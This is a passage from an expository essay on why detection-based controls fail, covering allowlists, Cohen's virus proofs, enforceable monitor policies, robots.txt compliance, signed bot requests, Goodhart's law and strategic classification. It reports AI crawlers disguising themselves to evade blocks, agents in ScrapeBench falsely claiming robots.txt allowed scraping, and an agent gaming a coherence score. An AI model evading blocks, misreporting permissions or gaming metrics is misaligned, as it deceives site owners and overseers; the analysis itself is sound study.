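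*Least privilege* means giving users and programs only the permissions their jobs require. A program that prints payslips needs to read the salary file and use the printer. If it can't change the file or connect to the internet, an attacker who takes it over can't raise anyone's salary or send the file to a stranger. The attacker can still print the salaries, so the principle limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Engineers who run AI agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with few or no connections to other systems, apply the same idea.

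*Open design* means that a control should still work when attackers know how it works. The only secret should be something small and replaceable, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Outsiders can then look for mistakes in the design without weakening the control. The design of a system with many users would also be hard to keep secret.

The secret also has to be hard to guess. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible passwords of four lower-case letters. Trying them all might defeat a person at a keyboard, but a computer that tries a million a second would finish in under half a second. A detector that relies on a secret marker is even more vulnerable, because the marker is part of the mechanism and every user it catches can start working out what it is.

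### Ten forbidden names and ten approved files

Suppose an office wants to stop staff from playing games on its computers. It begins with a denylist of ten program names, including "chess.exe". An employee renames the game "report.exe" and keeps playing. The office can add that name to the list, but there are about 209 billion possible names of eight lower-case letters alone.

The office then tries an allowlist of ten approved programs. It identifies each one by a *hash*, a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same value. Before running any file, the computer calculates its hash and checks whether it is on the list. The renamed game's hash isn't, so the computer blocks the game even if nobody at the office has heard of it. Renaming it "payroll.exe" after an approved program doesn't help, because the check doesn't use file names.

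| File an employee tries to run | Denylist of ten names | Allowlist of ten hashes |
|---|---|---|
| chess.exe | refused | refused |
| chess.exe, renamed report.exe | allowed | refused |
| payroll.exe, an approved program | allowed | allowed |
| payroll.exe, renamed wages.exe | allowed | allowed |
| payroll.exe, after a security update | allowed | refused |
| a new program for booking meeting rooms | allowed | refused |

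Checksums were a poor way to recognise forbidden songs on Napster because the slightest change to a file produced a new checksum. The same sensitivity helps an operator who uses an allowlist, which lets only programs with approved checksums run. An employee who changes one bit of an unapproved chess program gets another unapproved checksum, and one who changes a bit of the approved payroll program can no longer run it.

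The last two rows show the effect on harmless files. The computer blocks an employee's useful program for booking meeting rooms because its hash, like the chess game's, isn't on the list. The security update makes the payroll program safer but also changes its hash, so the office can't run the new version until somebody approves it. The denylist avoids both of these false positives, but it lets the renamed game through.

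The allowlist also doesn't control what people do with approved programs. If an approved spreadsheet program can run instructions stored in a document, an employee could open a document that contains a chess game and play it. The computer would allow this because it checks only the spreadsheet program and treats the game as data.

### Why no program can recognise every virus

The office could avoid these false positives if it had a detector that examined each new file and always judged correctly whether it was harmful. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no such detector can exist for computer viruses, which he defined as programs that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of the virus, possibly an altered one.

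His proof starts by supposing that somebody has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always answers "virus" or "not a virus", and is always right. A programmer could then write a program, C, that contains a copy of D and works as follows:

1. C asks D whether C is a virus.
2. If D answers "virus", C stops without infecting anything.
3. If D answers "not a virus", C infects another program.

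If D classifies C as a virus, C never infects anything, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D classifies C as not a virus, C infects another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong again. This contradicts the assumption that D is always right, so D can't exist. The proof doesn't depend on how D reaches its answers, so a faster computer or a cleverer method would not help.

Watching what programs do, instead of examining their code, doesn't solve the problem. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, gives the example of a compiler, which translates what programmers write into a form the computer can run. A compiler can produce a new version of itself, which fits his definition of a virus. Whether it does so depends on the text it is given, so the detector would have to judge that text, which brings back the original problem.

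This result rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but not one that makes few mistakes on the programs people actually write. A detector can also avoid one kind of error altogether by accepting more of the other. For example, one that refuses every program will never miss a virus. The office's allowlist refuses everything except ten approved programs. It lets no virus run as long as those programs are clean and can't run code from elsewhere, without having to determine which of the refused files are dangerous.

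Cohen also gave a more practical example. His sample virus put the line "1234567" at the start of each file it infected so that it would not infect the same file twice. A detector could look for that line and refuse to run the file, but the virus's author could then evade it by changing the line to "123456", much as a customer could get past Anthropic's detector by typing "hermes.md". Cohen concluded that for any particular virus, some detector can catch it, and for any particular detector, some virus can evade it. He described another virus that inserted random statements into each new copy of itself, so its appearance changed without anyone editing it.

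In a 1983 experiment, Cohen hid a virus in a new program for displaying files on a Unix computer and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. When people ran it, the virus could use their permissions to infect their other programs. He made five attacks with the administrators' consent, and each gave him complete control of the system within an hour, with an average time of under 30 minutes. The users had permission to do everything the virus did, so checking permissions alone could not have stopped it.

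Cohen therefore looked for limits that would stop infection without recognising it. A virus can travel along any chain of people who share programs, so the only policy he could prove safe was to isolate users from one another. Less drastic limits would require tracking exactly which data had influenced which, and he argued that this takes too much computation to be practical. A designer can make cautious estimates instead, but each one blocks some harmless sharing, and he argued that such a system moves towards isolation over time.

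A limit can also work as designed and still fail to stop the harm. In 1984 Cohen tested a virus on a Univac 1108 computer that enforced the Bell–LaPadula model, a set of secrecy rules. Under these rules, users can't read files above their security level or write to files below it, so secrets can't flow down. But a user with a high clearance could still run a program written at a lower level, which let Cohen's virus spread upwards without exploiting any flaw in the system. This was a small demonstration on a machine set aside for the purpose, but one case is enough to show that rules against leaks do not necessarily prevent infection.

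### What a monitor can enforce

Even a reference monitor that meets all three of Anderson's requirements can't enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied controls, such as reference monitors and firewalls, that watch a program's steps and halt it before a step that would break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only *safety properties*.

Roughly speaking, a safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, the rule judges each run of a program separately, and every run that breaks it does so at a definite step, after which nothing can put it right. Let Γ be the set of runs that the rule allows, σ a run, and σ[..i] its first i steps. Γ is a safety property if, for every σ:

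σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

For example, a rule might forbid a program to send any message after it has read a file, so that it can't leak the contents. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file yet. Until then, it allows both reading and sending. Afterwards, it allows everything except sending, and if the program tries to send a message, the monitor halts it before the message leaves. Once such a message has been sent, nothing the program does later can undo the violation.

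By contrast, a monitor can't enforce a rule that every customer who pays must eventually receive the service. If a customer pays on Monday and has received nothing by Friday, the seller's program hasn't broken the rule, because it could still deliver on Saturday. The same is true on every later day, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Halting the program would only guarantee that the customer gets nothing. The monitor can enforce a weaker rule, that after taking payment the program does nothing except deliver, but the program can obey that rule by doing nothing at all.

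A monitor can observe only one run of a program, and only up to the present. It can't allow a forbidden sequence of steps on the chance that later steps will make up for it, because the program might stop there. If it intervenes, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Any rule it can enforce within these limits is therefore a safety property.

Some secrecy rules also fail because the monitor observes only the actual run of a program. Whether the output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different.

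Adding a deadline turns the delivery rule into a safety property. If the seller has to deliver within three days and hasn't, the rule is broken at a definite moment, when the third day ends. Schneider showed that a monitor still can't enforce such a rule, because halting the program doesn't stop the deadline from passing. Basin et al. (2012) refined his account by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

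A designer can sometimes replace an unenforceable rule with one that a monitor can enforce. For example, a third party that holds the customer's money until the service arrives can enforce the rule that the seller never gets paid before delivering. The customer may still wait forever, but the seller can't keep the money without delivering.

The monitor's designer also has to define the forbidden steps correctly. Schneider says the rule about messages works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending one, including any "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. If the designer overlooks one, a program can use it to leak the file. The rule has the same weakness as the office's list of games, since it allows any step that the monitor doesn't recognise as sending. A stricter monitor would list the few things a program may do after reading a file and refuse everything else.

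### Machine guards and the test for a control

Workplace safety specialists also prefer limits that are built in. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency, ranks measures against workplace hazards in this order:

1. Elimination removes the hazard, for example by changing the process so that nobody needs a sharp tool.
2. Substitution replaces it with something safer.
3. Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, keep the hazard away from workers.
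4. Administrative controls change how people work, through measures such as training and rest breaks.
5. Personal protective equipment includes gloves, hard hats and safety glasses.

A guard over a saw blade is an engineering control, so it ranks above an instruction to keep hands clear. The guard stays in place even when a worker is too tired or hurried to follow the instruction. The CDC explains that the top three kinds of control work "without significant human interaction".

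The agency's advice on engineering controls is close to Anderson's on computers. The best controls are part of the original design, prevent users from interfering with them, and don't make the job harder. The last point matters because a worker with a quota may remove a guard that slows the saw down.

The comparison with machine guards is limited because workers don't usually want to injure themselves. A guard mainly has to cope with carelessness and haste, while a computer system may face people who gain from defeating it. In the security engineers' view, the system's controls therefore have to meet a harder test than a machine guard does. They must still work when the people subject to them know exactly how they work and want to defeat them.

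The office's allowlist passes this test for programs that employees bring in. Even if every employee could read the ten hashes, the chess game still wouldn't run. A password system can pass too, since knowing how it works doesn't reveal anyone's password. The denylist of names fails as soon as an employee reads it. Audio fingerprinting falls in between, since it fails only if both users agree to scramble the song.

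Passing the test doesn't make a control good. A computer that refuses to run anything would pass, and so would the Univac's secrecy rules, which did nothing to stop the virus. Some useful controls, such as spam filters, fail the test. It matters most when one successful evasion would do serious harm, as on the Air Force's shared computers.

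## The view that users should declare what they are running

In the HERMES.md case, Anthropic guessed from a file name which program had sent a request. Pico, who sells signed identity tokens for agents, argued that Anthropic should not have guessed. Under his proposal, each request would carry a signed statement identifying the agent that sent it, the harness the agent runs under and the usage policy that applies.

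Most of his reasons concern false positives. Someone who tried Hermes once and dropped it can leave the same file name behind as someone who runs it every day. The provider decides in private, so the customer can't correct a mistake before the charge arrives. A declaration describes the request it comes with, and the customer knows what the declaration contains. If Anthropic had billed by declaration in April, a customer who wasn't running Hermes would have declared nothing and stayed on the flat rate.

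Pico's argument is less useful on evasion. A Hermes user who declared the agent in April would have paid by the token, while one who didn't declare it and avoided the marker might have kept the flat rate. Pico advises developers not to hide their tools because hiding them "doesn't actually protect you", but this contradicts his own point about renaming the file.

Web crawlers offer much better evidence than one billing dispute, because websites have relied on them to identify themselves for about thirty years.

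### Names that visitors give themselves

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically, usually by following links. With each request, a browser or crawler sends a *user-agent string*, a line of text that names the software. The string from OpenAI's crawler for training data includes the name GPTBot, and the one from Google's search crawler includes Googlebot. Nothing in the string shows whether the name is true, and whoever runs the program can change it by editing one line.

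Site owners use these names in robots.txt, a file at the top level of a site that lists which crawlers may read which pages. For example, an owner might open the whole site to Googlebot, ask it to wait 15 seconds between pages, and ask all other crawlers to stay out of one folder. The convention dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, made it a formal specification in 2022. Crawlers can ignore the file, because it doesn't stop the server from sending them the pages. *terms.txt* (2026) describes robots.txt as "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system".

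In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University measured how well crawlers follow robots.txt files. They logged visits to 36 university websites over 40 days and recognised 130 bots by the names the bots gave. On one busy site, they also tried four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The first had almost no restrictions, the second asked all bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third told most bots to stay within one section of the site, and the fourth told most bots to stay off the site entirely. The last two versions exempted eight bots, mostly from search engines.

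For each bot, the researchers calculated the share of its waits or page requests that complied with the rule:

| Name the bot gave | Operator | 30-second wait | One section only | No access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| HeadlessChrome | unknown | 4% | 28% | 1% |

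Average compliance across all bots was 62% for the wait, 31% for the single section and 26% for the full ban. Kim and colleagues concluded that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules, but some of the fall comes from how they measured compliance. A bot that requested one page and left counted as having waited, and many bots were already waiting 30 seconds between pages before the site asked them to. Under the full ban, only requests for robots.txt itself counted as compliance, so a bot that obeyed by staying away was not counted as compliant.

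The researchers could score only bots that gave a recognisable name, and these made 42% of the recorded visits. The rest came from people and from programs that looked like people or gave obscure names. Some of the recognisable names were probably false. Of the 9,103 visits under the name Googlebot, 33 came from outside Google's network. Impostors had a reason to use that name, because the strict rules didn't apply to Googlebot. The university's filters had probably turned away other impostors before the researchers could count them.

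### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and sells tools for blocking bots. In August 2025 it accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, of disguising its crawler when a site blocked it. Corral, Singhal and colleagues described the test in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. They bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all bots in robots.txt, and set a firewall to block both of Perplexity's declared crawlers. When they asked Perplexity about the sites, it still gave details of their content.

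According to Corral and colleagues, Perplexity's blocked crawler came back with the user-agent string of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. It moved between networks and used internet addresses outside the company's published range. They estimated that Perplexity made 20 to 25 million declared requests a day and another 3 to 6 million in disguise. Because the user-agent string no longer identified the disguised crawler, they detected it using network signals and machine learning. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the disguised crawler to its blocking rules.

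iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* reported two main objections from Perplexity. One was that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it up to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a company that provides web browsing for AI agents. If so, Cloudflare's estimate of the disguised traffic is unreliable. But that wouldn't explain how Perplexity could describe pages on unpublicised sites that had blocked both its crawlers. Even if BrowserBase fetched those pages for Perplexity, the block failed.

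Perplexity also argued that an assistant that fetches a page to answer a user's question isn't a crawler. The robots.txt specification doesn't clearly settle this, since it doesn't mention fetches that a user triggers. OpenAI similarly states in its documentation that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT, because a person starts each fetch.

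OpenAI seems to have changed its practice. In Cloudflare's test, ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped when the file barred it, and Corral and colleagues held OpenAI up as a good example. Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, asked several AI services about pages on two websites they had set up. They put a tag in each page's address so that they could tell which service had requested it, whatever name its fetcher gave:

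- **Anthropic** gave its own name, and had requested robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests.
- **OpenAI** gave its own name but never requested robots.txt.
- **xAI**, which makes the chatbot Grok, gave the name of an ordinary Safari or Chrome browser. It typically sent six requests per question, and they came from more than a thousand networks.

The test sites allowed all crawlers, so Chen and colleagues didn't observe anyone breaking a ban. They also couldn't rule out that xAI had read robots.txt, because they had no way to recognise xAI's requests for it. But OpenAI's fetcher never requested the file, so it could hardly have been following the file's rules.

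Reading robots.txt doesn't guarantee compliance either. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested AI agents on scraping tasks. The GPT agent fetched the file every time but complied with the sites' rules only 14.2% of the time. In about 70% of the cases where agents scraped a site that explicitly prohibited it, they said robots.txt allowed it and disregarded the terms of service.

### How a signed request works

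Anyone can copy a user-agent string, but making a digital signature requires a private key, which the signer keeps secret. The signer gives out a linked public key that anyone can use to check the signature.

Web Bot Auth is a proposed system that uses signatures to identify crawlers and agents. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the procedure:

1. The operator publishes its public key in a file on its own domain.
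2. Before requesting a page, the agent uses its private key to sign a short text that includes the name of the site, the time of signing and an expiry time.
3. The agent sends the request with the signature, a list of what it covers and the address of the key file.
4. The site downloads the key file, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature against the public key.
5. If they match, the site applies its own policy for that operator. It might admit the agent, slow it down, charge it or refuse it.

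An impostor can send the address of Google's key file but can't produce a signature that matches Google's key. Someone who intercepts a genuine request could reuse its signature on the same site until it expires, so Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

A valid signature shows that someone with the operator's key signed the request, but not that the operator is honest or that the request is authorised. An operator that a site has banned can register another domain, publish a new key and start again. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". Signing is also optional. Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major warn that a site can't conclude anything about a sender from a missing signature.

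Web Bot Auth was still a draft in late 2026. In September an IETF working group replaced Meunier and Major's individual draft with its own version, which expires in March 2027 unless the group renews or finishes it. The group missed its April 30 target for submitting its specifications for approval, according to the online explainer *web-bot-auth*. The draft builds on a general method for signing web requests that is already a published specification.

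Some companies are using signatures before the standard is finished. According to Corral and colleagues, OpenAI was signing requests from ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web for users, by August 2025. Cloudflare checks signatures in its firewall and bot-management products. It's unclear how much AI traffic carries a signature.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A site may know whose account is in use but not whether a person or a program is using it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose AI agent can log in to a shopper's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon claimed Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

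In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon, citing "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken a computer-fraud law. The Ninth Circuit overturned the ban on August 4. It held that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reported. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the trial court.

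Appeals judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its computer-fraud claims against Perplexity, and they didn't require Amazon to serve Comet. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". But while the ruling stands, a site in Amazon's position can't count on computer-fraud laws to make a developer identify its agent, so the site has to give the developer or the user a reason to do so.

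### When it pays to declare

Websites currently often block crawlers that identify themselves honestly. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the robots.txt files of the fifty largest sources in a collection of web images and text for training AI. Among items from sites whose files named GPTBot, 93% came from sites that barred it entirely. The equivalent figure for Google's image-search crawler was zero.

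Site owners have a good reason to treat search crawlers and AI crawlers differently, because search engines send them readers. In mid-2025 Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000, according to Cloudflare data in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). Some owners welcome AI crawlers. *terms.txt* notes that GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often bar by name and also the one they most often allow by name. But an operator that expects to be banned has little reason to identify itself.

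Suppose access to a site is worth $10 to an agent's user and signing costs nothing. The table shows what the user gains, after any fee, under five invented policies.

| The site's policy | User declares the agent | User stays silent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses declared agents, admits undeclared ones free | $0 | $10 | silence |
| Charges declared agents $4, admits undeclared ones free | $6 | $10 | silence |
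| Charges declared agents $4, undeclared ones $7 | $6 | $3 | declaring |
| Charges declared agents $4, detects and refuses half of undeclared ones | $6 | $5 on average | declaring |
| Charges declared agents $4, refuses all undeclared ones | $6 | $0 | declaring |

More generally, let V be the value of access, f the fee for a declared agent, and q the probability that the site detects an undeclared agent and refuses it. Declaring is worth V − f and silence is worth (1 − q)V on average, so declaring pays when:

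f < qV

With V at $10 and q at one half, the fee has to be below $5. If the site catches only one undeclared agent in ten, the fee has to be below $1. Slowing undeclared agents can have the same effect as refusing some of them, because it also reduces the value of not declaring. But if the site refuses every declared agent, declaring is worth nothing, and not declaring is better as long as the site misses any undeclared agents.

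If a user who is caught also incurs a penalty L, such as the value of a suspended account, declaring is the better choice when f < q(V + L). The penalty helps a provider whose customers want to keep their accounts, but it does less against a crawler operator that can move to a new domain in an afternoon.

Both conditions depend on q, so declaration doesn't remove the need for detection. A public website can't refuse all unsigned requests, because its human readers don't sign theirs. It still has to separate people from undeclared agents, which is the problem declaration was supposed to solve. Cloudflare said Perplexity's disguised crawler could not pass its challenges, which are tests meant to admit people and block bots. But *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites research that these tests don't reliably stop AI agents that browse the web.

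The problem is easier where every legitimate sender can sign its messages. Gmail's rule that bulk senders must authenticate their mail is practical because a company that sends thousands of messages can set up authentication once and wants its mail to arrive.

Anthropic could go further than a public website can, since customers reach its models only through software and an account. It could refuse any request that lacks a signature from an approved program, which is a form of default deny. But requests that Hermes sends through `claude -p` would carry Claude Code's valid signature and no mention of Hermes. Hermes would have to declare itself, and under the April policy its user would then have lost the flat rate.

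## The view that the rule measures the wrong thing

Heavy use strained Anthropic's systems, and a program's name is a poor guide to how much computing its owner uses. Even with a perfect system of declarations, Anthropic would know only which program had sent each request. Some people therefore see evasion as a symptom of a badly chosen rule. The rule-maker acts on a proxy, and once people gain by changing the proxy, it stops tracking the target. A better detector doesn't help for long, because it still detects the same proxy.

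### Goodhart's law

The best-known version of this argument comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s many central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly. They looked for a measure of the money supply, such as total cash and bank deposits, that had moved in step with national income and therefore with inflation, and they set a target for its growth. Britain changed its system of monetary control in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described the experience as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

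*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a blog about central banking, describes Goodhart's observation that each country tended to target the measure with the steadiest record. By 1975 many of these statistical relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of the breakdowns, but the worst seemed to be in the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

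Goodhart meant his law as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on a few observations and no deeper analysis. In 1997, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version people usually quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

People change their behaviour when a measure starts to matter. For example, a limit on one kind of deposit gives banks a reason to offer another kind that the target doesn't count. On this account, the authorities may also be at fault. They want to show that they have met the target they set, so they may ignore manipulation that they notice.

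Chance may also have contributed. When a central bank picks the steadiest of several relationships, it tends to pick one that looked steady partly by chance, and that relationship tends to be less steady afterward. This would happen even if no bank or depositor changed its behavior, so Goodhart's remark covers more than one kind of failure.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms:

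- *Regressional*: the measure contains some noise, so anyone who selects high scores also selects errors. A basketball team that picks players by height alone gets some tall people who can't play, to use an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019).
- *Extremal*: the relationship holds in ordinary conditions and fails in extreme ones. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings no longer predict the damage.
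- *Causal*: the rule-maker's own action changes the relationship. Somebody who builds many windmills on a windy site may slow the wind there.
- *Adversarial*: other people, who have different aims, change the relationship. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The regressional variant is the easiest to put into numbers. Let M be the measure, G the goal and e random noise, so that M = G + e. Suppose G and e are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. Someone who scores 10 on the measure will then score 5 on the goal on average. A selector who knows this can correct for it, which is why *Embedded Agency* treats this variant as the easiest to beat. The correction gives a better estimate but doesn't remove the noise, and Manheim and Garrabrant say no inexact measure can avoid the problem.

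How much harm this does depends on how often the measure is badly wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They proved that which form occurs depends on the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal, and that the strong form is more likely when very large gaps are common enough.

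Renaming a file is an example of the adversarial variant. Manheim and Garrabrant use *metric manipulation* to mean setting a measure directly without changing what it is meant to measure, as when a teacher alters grades. They count this as causal if the teacher is the one who relies on the grades, and as adversarial if the teacher answers to somebody else. A Hermes user who changes "HERMES.md" to "hermes.md" is like the teacher who answers to somebody else. The incentive to rename the file also fits Manheim and Garrabrant's account of the cobra effect, because nobody had a reason to avoid the string until Anthropic charged for it.

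Most examples of Goodhart's law involve raising a score, whereas someone evading a rule removes the sign that the rule detects. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a typical case, in which an AI agent had to improve a system that sorted items into a hierarchy of groups. The agent raised the coherence score by creating more and smaller groups, until many at the lower levels contained a single item and the hierarchy was useless. The researchers then limited the number of levels and added a usability score. In 15 runs after that, the agent never met all three of their criteria at once.

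The agent's score and the Hermes user's file name could both change while the thing each was supposed to indicate stayed the same. But the two cases differ in intent. The agent did what the researchers had asked, and a scout who picks tall players isn't trying to deceive anyone, whereas an evader knows or guesses what the rule-maker is looking for and deliberately removes it.

The detector's mistakes are also harder to see. When a team selects players for height, the coach can see its mistakes on the court. Anthropic's detector selected people who carried the marker, so it gave Anthropic no reason to examine anyone who had removed it.

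For the same reason, more data helps the team more than it helps Anthropic. The coach can watch more games and learn how much height matters. Records from before April might have correctly shown that people who mention HERMES.md often run Hermes, but a million more would not have shown what those people would write once the name cost them money. Data from after the change is more useful, as Graham's spam filter showed, but somebody has to identify the cases that the filter missed.

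### Setting a threshold for people who will respond to it

A rule-maker can try to predict how people will respond to a rule and allow for it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game with two moves. The rule-maker first publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features. Each person then changes those features if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The rule-maker wants to classify people correctly according to their original features.

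Their opening example is school admissions. Studies have found that pupils do better when their parents own more books, so a school might be tempted to count books. Once parents learn that the school does this, they can fill the attic with unread books.

Suppose past data showed that pupils whose families owned at least 100 books did well and the rest didn't. A place is worth $600 to a family and a book costs $10. A family will buy up to 59 books, because the sixtieth would bring the cost to the full value of the place. If the school sets the threshold at 100, every family that starts with at least 41 books gets in. To admit only families that started with at least 100, the school has to raise the threshold by 59, to 159.

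| Books before the rule | Threshold of 100 | Threshold of 159 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | rejected (70 more would cost $700) | rejected |
| 45 | buys 55 for $550, admitted | rejected |
| 99 | buys 1 for $10, admitted | rejected (60 more would cost $600) |
| 100 | admitted | buys 59 for $590, admitted |
| 130 | admitted | buys 29 for $290, admitted |
| 160 | admitted | admitted |

The higher threshold admits exactly the families the school wanted, but many of them now have to buy books they don't need. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that such corrections also widen the gap between the burdens that disadvantaged and advantaged groups bear to be accepted.

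In general, if acceptance is worth g and each unit of the feature costs c, the threshold has to rise by roughly g/c, so a cheaper feature needs a larger correction. At $1 a book, families would buy up to 599, and the school would need a threshold of 699. At ten cents, it would need 6,099. If books were free, every family could reach any number the school chose, so no threshold would separate the two groups of pupils. The school would either admit everyone who wanted a place or choose on some basis other than books.

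Anthropic's marker was like the free books. A string is also either present or absent, so Anthropic had no higher threshold to move to.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a shifted threshold is the best possible rule for a wide class of costs, which they call *separable*. Let x be a person's original features and y the features after any change. The cost of moving from x to y is separable if it has the form:

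c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

In the book example, c₁ and c₂ are both the price of a household's books, so a family pays only for the extra ones. When there are several features, each with a fixed cost per unit of change, the best rule weights each feature by that cost, adds them up, and accepts anyone whose total is above a certain level. How well a feature predicted the target in the past doesn't determine its weight. A feature that people can change for free gets no weight, because otherwise everyone would set it to the best value and it would no longer distinguish anybody.

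Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They used 15 features and estimated what a spammer would lose by changing each one. Removing a web address would be a large loss, because the spam needs it to bring in customers, while changing the number of words would be a small one. Their classifier beat a standard one that took no account of gaming, even when spammers gamed only a little and the estimated losses were partly wrong. However, they simulated the spammers' responses and called their own estimates of the losses "rather arbitrary".

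The theorem also relies on assumptions that many rule-makers can't meet. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls separable costs a "strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement". Hardt and colleagues showed that without them, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it quickly for large populations. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), even finding a locally best rule is hard.

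A rule-maker may also not know how hard a change is for each person. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a rule-maker who publishes one rule after another and learns from how people respond. This is closer to Napster's situation, though Napster faced millions of people who could learn from one another.

Hardt and colleagues reject keeping the rule secret as a lasting alternative to allowing for people's response to it, because details leak and outsiders can work out a rule from its decisions, as sasha-id did.

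### When adapting to a rule is an improvement

The school's parents changed a number without changing their children. But some rules lead people to change in ways the rule-maker wants. If a school admits pupils on a good mathematics test, many applicants will learn mathematics. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate gaming from improvement by what happens to the target. Let Y be the quality that the rule-maker cares about and f the rule. The improvement is:

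I(f) = average of Y after people respond to f − average of Y before

If I(f) is positive, the rule produces improvement. If it is zero or negative, they say that the rule encourages gaming.

Their running example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule can make applicants more skilled. But if good engineers just tend to contribute more, applicants who start contributing to get the job don't become better engineers. Skill and contributions are correlated in both cases, so the company's records could look the same.

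Miller and colleagues proved that anyone who can reliably design rules that produce improvement must have solved this causal problem. They imagine a machine that takes data and costs and either supplies such a rule or reports that none exists. Suppose a researcher knows that A and B are directly linked but not which one causes the other. The researcher does the following:

1. Treat B as the quality to improve.
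2. Set the costs so that people can afford to change only A.
3. Ask the machine for a rule that improves B.

If the machine supplies a rule, changing A must change B, so A causes B. If it returns none, B causes A. By repeating this for each link, the researcher could find the direction of every cause in the data. Observation alone generally can't settle those directions, so the machine must have used some causal knowledge. A company without such knowledge would need an experiment, such as paying some engineers to contribute and testing whether they improve.

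The theorem assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average, which holds in many standard models but not in all. It also doesn't require a rule to look only at causes. In one of the paper's examples, a rule that relies on a symptom still produces improvement, because changing the cause and the symptom together is easier than faking the symptom. Similarly, the score on a good mathematics test doesn't make anyone better at mathematics, but studying may be the easiest way to raise it.

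The same distinction applies to prohibitions. A Hermes user could have avoided the charge by uninstalling Hermes, which was the improvement Anthropic wanted, or by changing a commit message. A rule enforced by detecting a marker changes conduct only if giving up the conduct is the easiest way to remove the marker.

### Volkswagen's laboratory test

Measuring the right thing may not be enough if the measurement is made in artificial conditions. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. American and European regulators measured these gases directly, but in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and following a published schedule of speeds. The result was a proxy for the car's emissions on the road.

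Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests. According to US regulators, the software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the test, the car ran its emissions controls fully, and at other times it reduced them. Under US law, such software is a *defeat device*.

Volkswagen had in effect built its own detector to identify regulators. It looked for features that were present every time regulators ran their standard test, and the regulators didn't know that those features mattered.

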